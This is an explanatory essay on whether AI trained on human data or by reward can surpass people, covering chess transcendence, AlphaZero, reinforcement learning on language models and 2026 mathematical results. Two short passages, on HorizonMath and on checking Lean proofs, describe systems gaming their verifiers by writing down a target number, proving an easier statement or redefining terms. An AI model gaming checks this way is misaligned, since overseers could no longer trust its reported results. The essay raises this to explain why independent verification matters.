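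In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) tested sixty people on the task language models are trained to do, guessing each token in passages from the web before seeing it. The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3, a large model from 2020. A model with only 125 million weights beat every participant. Practice didn't seem to help, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%.

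The gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, so some of it may come from the odd way models divide up text. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have won because they store more general knowledge than people do, and that a good predictor can still be a poor planner. But even small models had passed human level at next-token prediction, the task they were trained on, while people still wrote much better than they did. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that people also learn by predicting what they will sense next, and nobody takes that as a full description of what people can do.

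### Able to predict, disposed to imitate

Yudkowsky argues that a model which writes like a person may be more capable than a person. He compares it to an actress who knows you so well that she can predict which mistakes you will make. If she plays you on stage, she will make those mistakes, even if she would never make them herself. The comparison also implies that the model's extra capability may never appear in what it writes. For example, if the text so far reads like the work of a confused student, the most likely continuation is another confused sentence.

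In a hypothetical example from Cunningham, a model has learned a pattern in the movements of Venus that no astronomer knows, but whether its output reflects that pattern depends on the wording of the prompt. If someone asks where Venus will be on June 16, the most likely continuation is the answer an astronomer would give. If the prompt is the start of an observation, such as "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", the most likely continuation is where Venus will actually be. Cunningham says he knows of no clear case in which a language model has outdone people this way.

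Users can also change how a model chooses among its predictions without changing its weights. This is enough to make some models trained to imitate people better than everyone they imitate.

### A vote among five experts

Suppose five experts each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 68% of the time, so someone who knows nothing about the subject can do better than any of the five by going with the majority. With 25 such experts the majority is right about 85% of the time, and with 101 about 98%.

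Majority voting doesn't help if the experts all make the same mistakes. If all five learned from one faulty textbook and are wrong about the same 40% of questions, the majority is also right 60% of the time, and adding more experts who used that textbook changes nothing. Voting can even lower accuracy when a question is misleading. If each of five independent experts has only a 40% chance of answering correctly, the majority is right just 32% of the time.

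A language model can take something like a vote, because it learns from many writers and gives each possible continuation of a text a probability. If 60% of writers would continue a text one way and 40% another, a model that imitates them well will give those continuations probabilities of about 60% and 40%. Whether it then follows the majority depends on a setting called temperature.

### Chess models that outplay their sources

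A network gives each option i a score, z<sub>i</sub>, and the temperature τ determines how those scores become probabilities:

P(i) = exp(z<sub>i</sub>/τ) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub>/τ)

At τ = 1, the formula gives the probabilities the network learned from its data. At τ = 0.5, it squares each probability and then rescales them to add up to 100%, which favours the most likely option. As τ approaches zero, that option's probability approaches 100%.

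Suppose a model learns from two chess players who face the same position. Each plays the best move, B, 45% of the time but plays a bad move more often, and the two prefer different bad moves.

| | Move A | Move B (best) | Move C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 55% | 45% | 0% |
| Player 2 | 0% | 45% | 55% |
| Model at τ = 1 | 27.5% | 45% | 27.5% |
| Model at τ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 57.2% | 21.4% |
| Model at τ = 0.1 | 0.7% | 98.6% | 0.7% |

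In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) define transcendence as a model trained to imitate experts performing better than any of them. They prove that this can't happen at a temperature (τ) of 1 if every expert is equally likely to have supplied the answer in each position. A perfect imitator then earns the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's score. In the table, the model at τ = 1 finds the best move 45% of the time, as often as each player. At a low temperature, the model can do better than all of its experts if the option they choose most often as a group is usually a good one.

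To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained networks with 50 million weights on games people played on the website Lichess in 2023. Each network learned to predict the next character in games written as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The researchers did not give the networks a board, the rules or the players' ratings, or reward them for winning. They trained one network only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300 and a third on players up to 1500, about average for the site. Each network then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three levels of difficulty. A network that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

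At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, well above any of those players. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 also played at about 1500, so it did not surpass the best of them.

The gains came mostly from a small number of positions. Weak players often play sensibly until they make a serious blunder, but they blunder at different moments, so most of them avoid it in any one position. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move the 1000-rated model might make. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average chance from 37.8% to 40%, with much larger gains in some positions. The model also chose Stockfish's top-ranked move 30% of the time, up from 23%.

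Zhang and colleagues think the model capped at 1500 failed to improve because its data had less variety. In common positions, players in the 1500 dataset disagreed less about what to play than those in the 1300 dataset, who disagreed less than those in the 1000 dataset. Scattered mistakes may be what separates a player rated 1000 from one rated 1500, but they aren't what separates a player rated 1500 from one rated 2000. Players at 1500 mostly share the same weaknesses, so a vote among them can't correct those weaknesses.

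Three datasets are weak evidence for this explanation. All three networks were the same size, and perhaps a network of that size that is never shown the board reaches a rating of about 1500 whatever games it learns from. But *Transcendence*, a blog post about the work (Zhang and Malach, 2024), mentions that Maia 1, a network of a different design, learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 and also plays at about 1500.

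The data-limit argument fails as a general rule, because these chess models learned only by imitating people, yet outplayed everyone they imitated. A good player would still beat them. Zhang and colleagues warn that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find new solutions "that a human expert would be incapable of devising".

They also tried lower temperatures on language models with between 163 million and 7 billion weights, which answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The answers improved, which shows that the method carries over to language. But the researchers compared each model only with itself at other temperatures, so the test doesn't show that the models surpassed the people who wrote their training text.

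### Choosing the right expert and combining what experts know

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, describe voting as one of three ways an imitator can surpass its sources. A model can also learn which source to follow on each subject, or combine facts known to different sources. To study all three, they built a large network of facts about people and places, which they invented so that no model could have encountered the facts before. They also created simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and wrote short texts about them.

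In the voting experiment, each expert was right about a random 20% of the facts and wrong about the rest. After learning from 100 such experts, GPT-2 got more than 80% of the facts right at a temperature of 0. It could do this because about 20 of the 100 experts give the right answer to each question, while the other 80 scatter their votes over many wrong ones. At a temperature of 1, the model did about as well as a single expert.

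Real people's mistakes are rarely that scattered. Most people who are wrong about a medical question may well believe the same myth, and a vote would then repeat it. A model can still learn the right answer if doctors write most of the text on the question. Abreu and colleagues tested this with experts who each knew 10% or only 1% of the facts, concentrated in certain topics. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy, and it did better when the experts kept more strictly to what they knew.

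Cunningham suggests that a model trained on children's scans labeled by a children's radiologist and animal scans labeled by a veterinary radiologist could outperform either radiologist overall. The same process fails when the people who write most about a subject know the least about it. When he asked GPT-4 in 2023 for the characteristics of people born under Virgo, it listed them as if they were facts, because astrologers write most of the text about Virgos.

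Combining facts can produce an answer that nobody in the training data knew, whereas voting and choosing experts both need someone to have known it. Suppose one writer knows which town a composer was born in, another knows who founded that town, and nobody knows both. A model that learned from the two writers could name the founder of the composer's birthplace, though neither writer could. Abreu and colleagues asked a larger model, with a billion weights, such questions. It got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut such as always giving the most common answer of the right type.

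The model did better on new combinations when it saw more examples of combined facts in training, up to 80,000. Adding texts that stated the single facts in different words raised its score from 34% to 37%, though rewording the combined facts made no difference. The largest gain came from letting the model write down the intermediate step, here the name of the town, before answering. This raised its score above 60%, because it only had to recall one expert's fact at a time.

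Giving an answer that no source knew is closer to what a superintelligence would need than playing average chess without blunders. But joining two stated facts is far from making a scientific discovery, and the model was unreliable even at this when it had to do it in one step, scoring 34%. Abreu and colleagues say that their scheme doesn't cover "skill discovery", in which a model acquires a skill that none of its sources had.

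Models trained on real text provide some evidence of combination. Cunningham points out that GPT-3 could answer questions in Catalan fairly well, although Catalan made up only about 0.02% of its training text. He infers that it could answer questions in Catalan whose answers no Catalan speaker knows. That is plausible, since most of its knowledge must have come from text in other languages, but he doesn't cite a test of it.

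### Does imitation level off near the best humans?

The blog post *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* argues in detail that training on human text limits a model to imitating people, and that making the model larger will only improve the imitation. ("FOOM" is slang for a sudden, runaway increase in an AI's abilities.) The internet contains no text by anyone with an IQ of 1,000, so a model has no examples of how such a person would write. Film writers have a similar problem when they try to portray a genius, and they tend to make predictable mistakes.

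A model might still extrapolate some way beyond its data, and the post supposes that it could reach an IQ of 240. To go further, engineers would need a new internet written by models at that level. The post estimates that this would take 2.4 times as much text as the present internet, and 2.4 times as much computing to produce each piece. The total would be nearly six times the computing needed to produce the present internet by simulating its writers, and each further step would multiply it again.

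The IQ figures are guesses, and the post doubts whether scores that high mean anything. But its reasoning about cost is sensible and gives grounds for expecting slower progress from imitation alone. It doesn't support the claim that a model can never surpass the people it learned from, because the post expects AI systems that are "noticeably smarter than the smartest human who has ever lived", though not a runaway process that continues from there.

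Comparisons between models and people give some support to the idea of levelling off. SciTechDaily reports on a large study led by Karim Jerbi, a psychologist at the Université de Montréal, in which language models did better than the average person on certain measures of creativity, but the most creative people did better than every model. This would be expected if imitation mostly produces a polished version of what people usually write. However, the study covers only the models the team tested, so it doesn't establish a limit on what models can do.

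Mistakes that all writers share are harder to overcome, since neither voting nor choosing the best expert can remove them. But training text contains records of the world as well as people's opinions about it, and the two can conflict. Astronomers in Tycho Brahe's time generally believed that the planets moved in circles or combinations of circles. Brahe's measurements of Mars led Johannes Kepler to reject this. A model trained to predict those measurements would be penalized for sharing the common belief, even if every astronomer in its training text held it. Someone would still have to prompt the model in a way that brought out the measurements rather than the belief.

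An imitator can also surpass an expert by being faster. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) notes that a model that has learned an expert's method can apply it to problems far larger than the expert could handle in practice. Some problems are too large for any expert to finish, so speed can let a model solve what no expert could, even if it adds no new skill, as a defender of the data limit may say and the defender of the author limit said about Deep Blue.

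Researchers still study how much a model can gain over its teachers, often by training a strong language model on the answers of a weaker one. *Trust Functions* (2026) claims "near-lossless" results from a student that learns when to trust its weak teacher. This is closer to real practice than chess or invented facts, but a strong student has already learned a lot elsewhere, so its success doesn't show that it got everything from the weak teacher's answers. The page about Brahe mentions signs that recent systems can do new mathematical work and outperform human mathematicians in some ways, but companies also train such systems by rewarding results, so these achievements can't be credited to imitation alone.

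### Training on a model's own output

If human text runs out or limits progress, engineers might try to get past this by training new models on text that older models wrote. Doing this carelessly makes the new models worse, which researchers call model collapse.

Rare things are lost first. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a certain bird, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes a thousand documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the bird. In that case, a model trained only on those documents would not learn about the bird, and neither would any later model in the series. Each generation loses more of what was unusual in the original text, and the errors of earlier generations build up.

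Low temperatures make this worse, because a model that always gives the most common answer drops all the others immediately. The method that raised the chess models to 1500 would therefore probably work only once. If they played a million games against each other at a temperature of 0.001, those games would contain very little disagreement for a new model trained on them to resolve by majority vote.

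Collapse is a danger mainly when each model learns only from the output of the one before. In experiments, researchers have avoided much of the harm and kept the benefits of the extra text by filtering what the models write, keeping it varied and still mixing in human text. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model on how the documents in a human collection relate to one another, use it to write a vast new collection, and then train on both. Ordinary pretraining concentrates on patterns within a single document, so the new text can highlight connections in the human writing that a model would otherwise tend to miss.

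Such text can't contain fresh observations of the world, because the model hasn't made any. What it can add depends largely on how it is filtered. If people or other models keep whatever looks right to them, they will also keep the mistakes they all share. A program that checks a mathematical proof line by line doesn't share those mistakes, and it can approve a proof that no person has written. In a postscript, *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* therefore exempts mathematics, and perhaps programming, from its argument. It suggests that AI mathematicians with an IQ of 1,000 might arrive long before AI scientists of the same level.

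## Can learning from results take a system beyond all human examples?

A program that checks proofs can approve one that no person has written, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. It is harder to start from 8,051 and find those two factors. If you try dividing by each prime in turn, starting with 2, the first that divides it exactly is the twenty-third, 83.

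A verifier is a procedure that checks whether an answer is correct without having to find it. It lets engineers train a system to do work they can't do themselves. Suppose an engineer can multiply but doesn't know how to factor. She can write a program that gives a neural network large numbers, multiplies the factors the network proposes, and compares the product with the original number. When they match, the program adjusts the network's weights to make the steps that led to the answer more likely. This is an example of reinforcement learning.

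The network might find a trick the engineer has never heard of, such as writing 8,051 as 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. She can reward the trick without understanding it, because multiplication confirms the answer however the network found it.

The network does have to succeed sometimes. If one proposal in fifty is right, a few thousand attempts give it plenty to learn from. But if the chance is one in a trillion, the network will almost certainly never earn a reward, and its weights won't improve however good the verifier is.

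The check also has to test what it is meant to test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes HorizonMath, a set of mathematics problems in which some proposed formulas are accepted if they match a precisely calculated number. A system could pass by just writing down the number, so HorizonMath uses a language model to reject such answers.

### AlphaZero's games against itself

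In a board game, the rules act as the verifier, because they determine who has won and even a poor player can apply them. Self-play is reinforcement learning in which a system improves by playing against versions of itself. It makes success less rare, because the opponent is never much better than the system. Samuel's checkers program practised this way in the 1950s, but it could only adjust the weights of terms that Samuel had written.

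Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave their program AlphaZero the rules of each game and no human games to copy. Its neural network starts with random weights. For any position, the network produces a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of the final result, v, where −1 is a loss and +1 is a win. The program then repeats three steps:

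1. It searches from the current position by trying out many lines of play. It favours moves that the network considers likely, that have led to promising positions, and that it has not yet tried much. The share of tries that each move receives gives a new set of probabilities, π.
2. It chooses moves for both sides according to π until the game ends. The rules then give the result, z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
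3. It uses gradient descent to bring v closer to z and p closer to π, and plays the next games with the new weights.

The error that gradient descent reduces is

l = (z − v)² − Σ<sub>a</sub> π<sub>a</sub> log p<sub>a</sub> + c‖θ‖²

Here a runs over the possible moves and θ stands for all the weights. The last term discourages large weights, and c sets how strongly.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The search finds that the first move loses a piece, so it changes the probabilities to 20%, 70% and 10%. The middle term of the error is then 1.18. It falls as the network's probabilities approach those from the search, and reaches its minimum of 0.80 when they match. If the network estimated the result at 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64, so training also raises the estimate for that position.

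The search usually chooses better moves than the network would alone, because it looks ahead. Training the network on those choices gives the next search better guesses to start from, so it can find even better moves. Game results correct mistakes that the search and the network share. If both overrate a certain kind of position, the program will lose from it more often than v predicts, and training will lower the estimate.

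AlphaZero used 5,000 specialized chips to play the games and another 64 to train the network. After four hours it overtook Stockfish, a chess program already stronger than any person. It took under two hours to overtake Elmo, the champion program in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and eight hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol at Go. After full training, it played 100 games against each of three programs.

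| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days of training | 60 | – | 40 |

The chess result may somewhat overstate AlphaZero's advantage over Stockfish, because Stockfish had a fixed minute per move and only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions, while AlphaZero ran on specialized chips. But even a narrower win over Stockfish would have put AlphaZero well beyond every human player.

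AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess while examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, so the objection that Deep Blue merely added speed to its builders' judgement doesn't apply to it. AlphaZero won because it was better at judging which lines were worth examining, which it had learned by playing. In Go, nobody could have supplied that judgement by hand, because, as *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, the game is so subtle that no scientist had found successful rules of thumb for it.

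People still designed AlphaZero's network and search, chose how to represent the board, and supplied the rules, which served as a perfect simulator. But they didn't supply any chess strategy. AlphaZero found the twelve most popular human openings by itself, and it beat Stockfish in a further match from each of them. The data-limit argument doesn't apply to a network that learns without human examples.

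### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

If AlphaZero has learned things about chess that people don't know, it should be possible to teach people some of them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this with four grandmasters, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, near the top of world chess.

The researchers looked for directions in the network's internal numbers that corresponded to plans, meaning sequences of moves with a common purpose. They kept a direction only if another AI could learn the idea from examples and use it. To remove what people already knew, they also dropped any idea they could reconstruct from the network's activity on human games at least as well as from its activity on AlphaZero's own games.

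They chose chess positions to illustrate each remaining idea. The grandmasters first tried to find the best move in some of these positions. They then saw AlphaZero's choices and calculations for the same positions, and finally tried new positions based on the same ideas.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

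In one position, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move that slightly weakens the black king's defences. This lets it give up its queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later and continue developing its pieces. The grandmaster had chosen a more natural bishop move, but called AlphaZero's "clever" after seeing the reason for it. In another position, AlphaZero advances a pawn in front of its own king, which players normally avoid.

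All four grandmasters improved, but each saw only 12 to 16 positions per stage, and the fourth grandmaster's gain was a single extra position. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's choices, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier positions. An answer also counted as "correct" only if it agreed with AlphaZero. The study is modest evidence that the program's advantage includes ideas as well as calculation, and that the best human players hadn't already learned those ideas.

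### Does reward give language models new abilities?

Companies now use a similar method on language models after pretraining. The model writes out its reasoning for a mathematics problem, and a program compares the final answer with the right one. If the task is to write code, a program runs the code on test cases. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kind of reasoning that passed. Nobody has to write the reasoning, though someone may have to know the final answer. If the program is a proof checker, nobody has to know the answer either.

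Unlike AlphaZero, a language model begins this training with skills it learned from human text. Rewards might give it new abilities, or only make it use its existing ones more reliably. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) argued for the second possibility.

Their measure was pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries is correct. If each independent try has a probability p of success, then

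pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

A model with a 2% chance of success on each try will nearly always fail if it gets only one try. In 100 tries, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87%.

Suppose a model trains on two problems. It often solves the easy one, earning many rewards, but rarely solves the hard one. Training might make it reliable on the easy problem but also make it stop trying the unusual approach that sometimes solved the hard one.

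| | Easy problem, per try | Hard problem, per try | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 93% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found a similar reversal in several model families. The trained models did better with one try, but the original models solved more problems when both had many tries. The trained models used reasoning that the original models would sometimes have produced. Training a model on a stronger model's answers did add new patterns of reasoning.

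If this is right, rewards work much like lowering the temperature of the chess models that learned from amateurs. Rewards make a model's best existing behaviour more frequent, but pretraining determines what the model can do.

Some of the original models' successes may be lucky guesses. If every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a program guessing at random has a 63% chance of being right at least once in 1,000 tries. Grading that checks only the final number would then count the problem as solved. But luck explains much less in programming, where the code has to pass its tests.

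More important, greater reliability can give a model a new ability. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish the task about 0.6% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it will finish about 61% of the time. It can now do a job it nearly always failed at before, without having learned any new kind of step.

It also matters how rarely the original model would have found an answer. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, including proofs that nobody has found. It "contains" those proofs only in the sense that Ashby's cubic centimetre of air contains correct equations. Training that raises the chance of a proof from one in a trillion to one in ten gives people a proof they could not in practice have got from the original model. Yue and colleagues showed more than a tiny probability, because their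 original models found answers within a number of tries that the researchers could run. But their experiments don't show what happens on problems where the original model would need a trillion tries.

AlphaZero shows that reinforcement learning can create skills, because it started with random weights. Any ceiling on language models must therefore come from how engineers apply the method or the tasks they apply it to. One likely cause is that a model earns no reward on problems it never solves, so it learns only from problems it can already sometimes solve. Engineers can try to overcome this with a curriculum of gradually harder problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that this can take a model beyond its original abilities.

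That reply appeared in June 2026, more than a year after the original paper, and researchers still have not settled the question. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 make a low ceiling hard to believe, but they don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. OpenAI has not released the model behind its largest batch of results, so outsiders can't test whether an earlier version would have found the same proofs with enough tries. Even if Yue and colleagues are right, the ceiling they describe is set by what the model learned in pretraining, not by how intelligent its engineers are.

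### Erdős problems on a fixed budget

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, publishes a set of very hard mathematics questions called FrontierMath Tier 4. Because the question writers know the answers, even a perfect score wouldn't show that a system can find something nobody knows, so open problems are a better test of that ability.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) introduced a set of 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose those he considered most interesting and difficult. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It works without human help or internet access but has a library of older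 mathematics papers.

Four of the five models that Epoch AI tested solved none of the problems. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved two, or 3%. Epoch AI then let Astra make more attempts with larger budgets and different setups, and Astra solved three more.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
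| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The five solutions were cheap, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000 because most failed. Astra made 172 attempts on the remaining problems without solving any. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, the chance of all 172 failing would be only about 3%. So more attempts with the same model probably would not have solved many more problems quickly.

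Other systems did better within weeks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the problems, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by October 29, many of them in a single release by OpenAI. That total isn't comparable with Astra's 3%, because it includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, and there was no common limit on cost or human help.

The fixed budget may also make Astra look weaker than it is, because writing a proof in Lean can take much more work than finding it. When an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance problem in May 2026, its written proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep earlier result that wasn't yet in Lean's library.

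Adamczewski and Bloom explain why controlled tests matter. They cite a lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that companies announce their successes but not their failures, often don't give the cost, and rarely make clear how much mathematicians helped. A solution may also borrow heavily from published work. Bloom had criticized the use of Erdős problems to measure AI, because many of those AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. But he regards AI's solution of three famous ones, including the unit distance problem, as a "watershed moment".

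### Which results have outsiders checked?

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Publishing the number of problems partly addresses Tao's complaint about hidden failures, but OpenAI did not publish its prompts, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

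Some of the claims are major, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is for computers to find even approximate solutions to certain problems, and an answer to a question about operator algebras that has been open since the 1940s. OpenAI consulted a panel of mathematicians about how to publish the work, but the panel did not endorse the findings.

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. It also revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, but AI-generated code needs several tests before anyone should trust it, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. As of mid-November, nobody had systematically run those tests on OpenAI's release. Most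 of the manuscripts therefore remain company claims, although Epoch AI counts some of the Erdős problems they cover as solved.

The tests are necessary because a system rewarded for passing Lean might pass without proving the intended statement. It could prove a similar but easier statement, or change a definition so that the statement becomes trivial. Lean has also had a bug that could let it accept a false proof. Epoch AI guards against this by comparing each submission with its own copy of the problem and rechecking the whole proof on a separate system.

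The most thoroughly checked of the year's famous results is a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof by working with Claude, Anthropic's model, and released it on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct.

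Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same proof file. Two tools confirmed that it proves the standard Lean version of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. Several independent proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proven unable to accept a false proof, assuming that ordinary set theory is sound. The certificate also covers whether the code states the right problem, which a Hindustan Times article, *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026), says nobody outside the team had reported confirming.

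Alpöge contributed to this result by choosing the approach and steering the work toward a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps. He admits that he is not yet an expert in those parts and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". So a mathematician at the company that built Claude could not fully explain what it had found, but other people could establish that it was correct.

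The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can "blow up", meaning that its speed in the equations becomes infinite in a finite time. OpenAI announced in September that about 10,000 AI agents had proved that it can when an outside force acts on the fluid. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists this result among theorems with formal proofs, alongside Fermat's Last Theorem. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, said that the problem had "apparently been settled" but that it would take its time over the review, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

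How independently OpenAI's system worked is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, asked whether OpenAI had drawn on drafts that he and Alpöge had kept in its coding tool. OpenAI denies this and says an internal investigation confirmed that his prompts could not have influenced the system. On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed a blow-up with no outside force. They have not yet released the numerical data that a key step depends on, so nobody else can fully check the claim.

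The certified proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and Astra's five Erdős solutions would remain even if every unchecked claim failed. People had tried and failed to prove the Riemann Hypothesis for more than 160 years, so the training text can't have contained a proof to copy. The proof may still combine ideas from that text. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small change in existing methods may be enough to solve even a famous problem, and that experts may need time to tell whether a solution is more than that. But human mathematicians also build on published ideas, and a new combination of ideas still goes beyond the human examples if it solves a problem nobody had been able to solve.

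### From clear tests to general superintelligence

AlphaZero played chess at a superhuman level in 2017, but a superintelligence would need a much wider range of abilities. Silver and colleagues had to train a separate network for each game, and each could play only that game. We can therefore conclude little from AlphaZero's success about other kinds of work, except that a lack of human examples need not stop a system from learning them.

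The mathematical results are broader. OpenAI's manuscripts range from number theory to statistical physics, and the same kinds of language model also write code and answer questions. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls results such as unit distance an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. But success in one part of mathematics doesn't guarantee success in another, and 51 of Bloom's 68 problems were still open on October 29. Current systems therefore can't settle every precisely stated question, though this doesn't show that they are weaker than people, who hadn't solved these problems either.

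Even in mathematics, a proof is only part of the work. Almost nobody doubted the Riemann Hypothesis, and mathematicians had hoped that a proof would give them new ideas to use elsewhere. "We really wanted to know why it was true," James Maynard of the University of Oxford told The New York Times. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, wrote that a proof and an understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things". Lean can check that a proof is valid, but it can't score how much an explanation helps people think or whether a new question is worth asking. A superintelligence would also have to be better than people at coming up with such explanations and questions.

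Checks also differ in how long they take. AlphaZero could learn the result of a game almost immediately and play again, so it gained more experience in a few hours than a person could in many lifetimes. A new drug may need years of trials before anyone knows whether it works, and faster computers can't make patients respond sooner. A system that learns only from such results would improve far more slowly, even with a perfectly reliable verifier. Many other tasks have no reliable verifier. If skills from mathematics and programming carry over to these fields, slow or missing checks may matter less. Researchers have to measure how far those skills carry over in each field, because success at proving theorems can't establish it.

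## Which limits do the engineers still set?

Engineers who train a system on results still choose its architecture, its data, the score that training is meant to raise, the computing budget and the tests they use to decide which version to keep. They don't supply the system's skills, but a bad choice can cap those skills, sometimes far below the engineers' own level, so the author-limit argument is true to that extent.

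### One layer or two

XOR, short for "exclusive or", is a rule that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Although the rule is simple enough for a child to apply, a single-layer network can't learn to apply it, however long it trains.

Such a network multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero. When both inputs are 0, the total is just the constant, which must be zero or less because the right output is 0. Switching on either input alone has to raise the total above zero, so both weights must be positive. Switching on both raises the total further, so the network outputs 1 when the right answer is 0, and no choice of weights gets all four cases right. If an engineer uses gradient descent to bring the total itself as close as possible to the four right answers, the total settles at 0.5 for every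 pair of inputs.

A second layer removes the problem. One unit in the first layer can detect whether at least one input is on, and another can detect whether both are on. The output unit subtracts the second unit's value from the first's.

| Inputs | At least one on | Both on | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

*The XOR Problem* counts 16 possible rules for two binary inputs, of which a single layer can represent all but XOR and its opposite. When Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published their proof of this limit in 1969, funding agencies took it as evidence that neural networks were a dead end. The proof was correct, but it concerned one architecture. Researchers already suspected that more layers would help, but they lacked a good way to train them until backpropagation. Yang (2025), in *XOR, perceptron, and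 Multi-layer Neural Networks*, notes that one hidden layer is enough to approximate any function, though training may not find the right weights.

Single-layer networks cannot compute XOR, which everyone who built them could work out in their heads, so the networks' limit was well below their designers' intelligence. A student can remove that limit by adding a second layer, without being any cleverer than those designers.

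### A reversed sign

The score can also be wrong. Samuel's checkers program adjusted most of its weights by itself, but he fixed the sign of the term that counted pieces, so that having more pieces than the opponent counted as good. Samuel pointed out that with the sign reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces. Learning would not correct this, because the program would only get better at giving its pieces away.

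An engineer who chose the wrong sign would have a program that loses to a child at ordinary checkers, but the program's skill would still grow. It might become very hard to beat at give-away checkers, even for the engineer. A wrong objective changes what the program becomes good at, which is a separate matter from how good it becomes. Choosing the sign is also a tiny contribution, and Samuel said that a programmer who didn't know the right one could find it by testing both.

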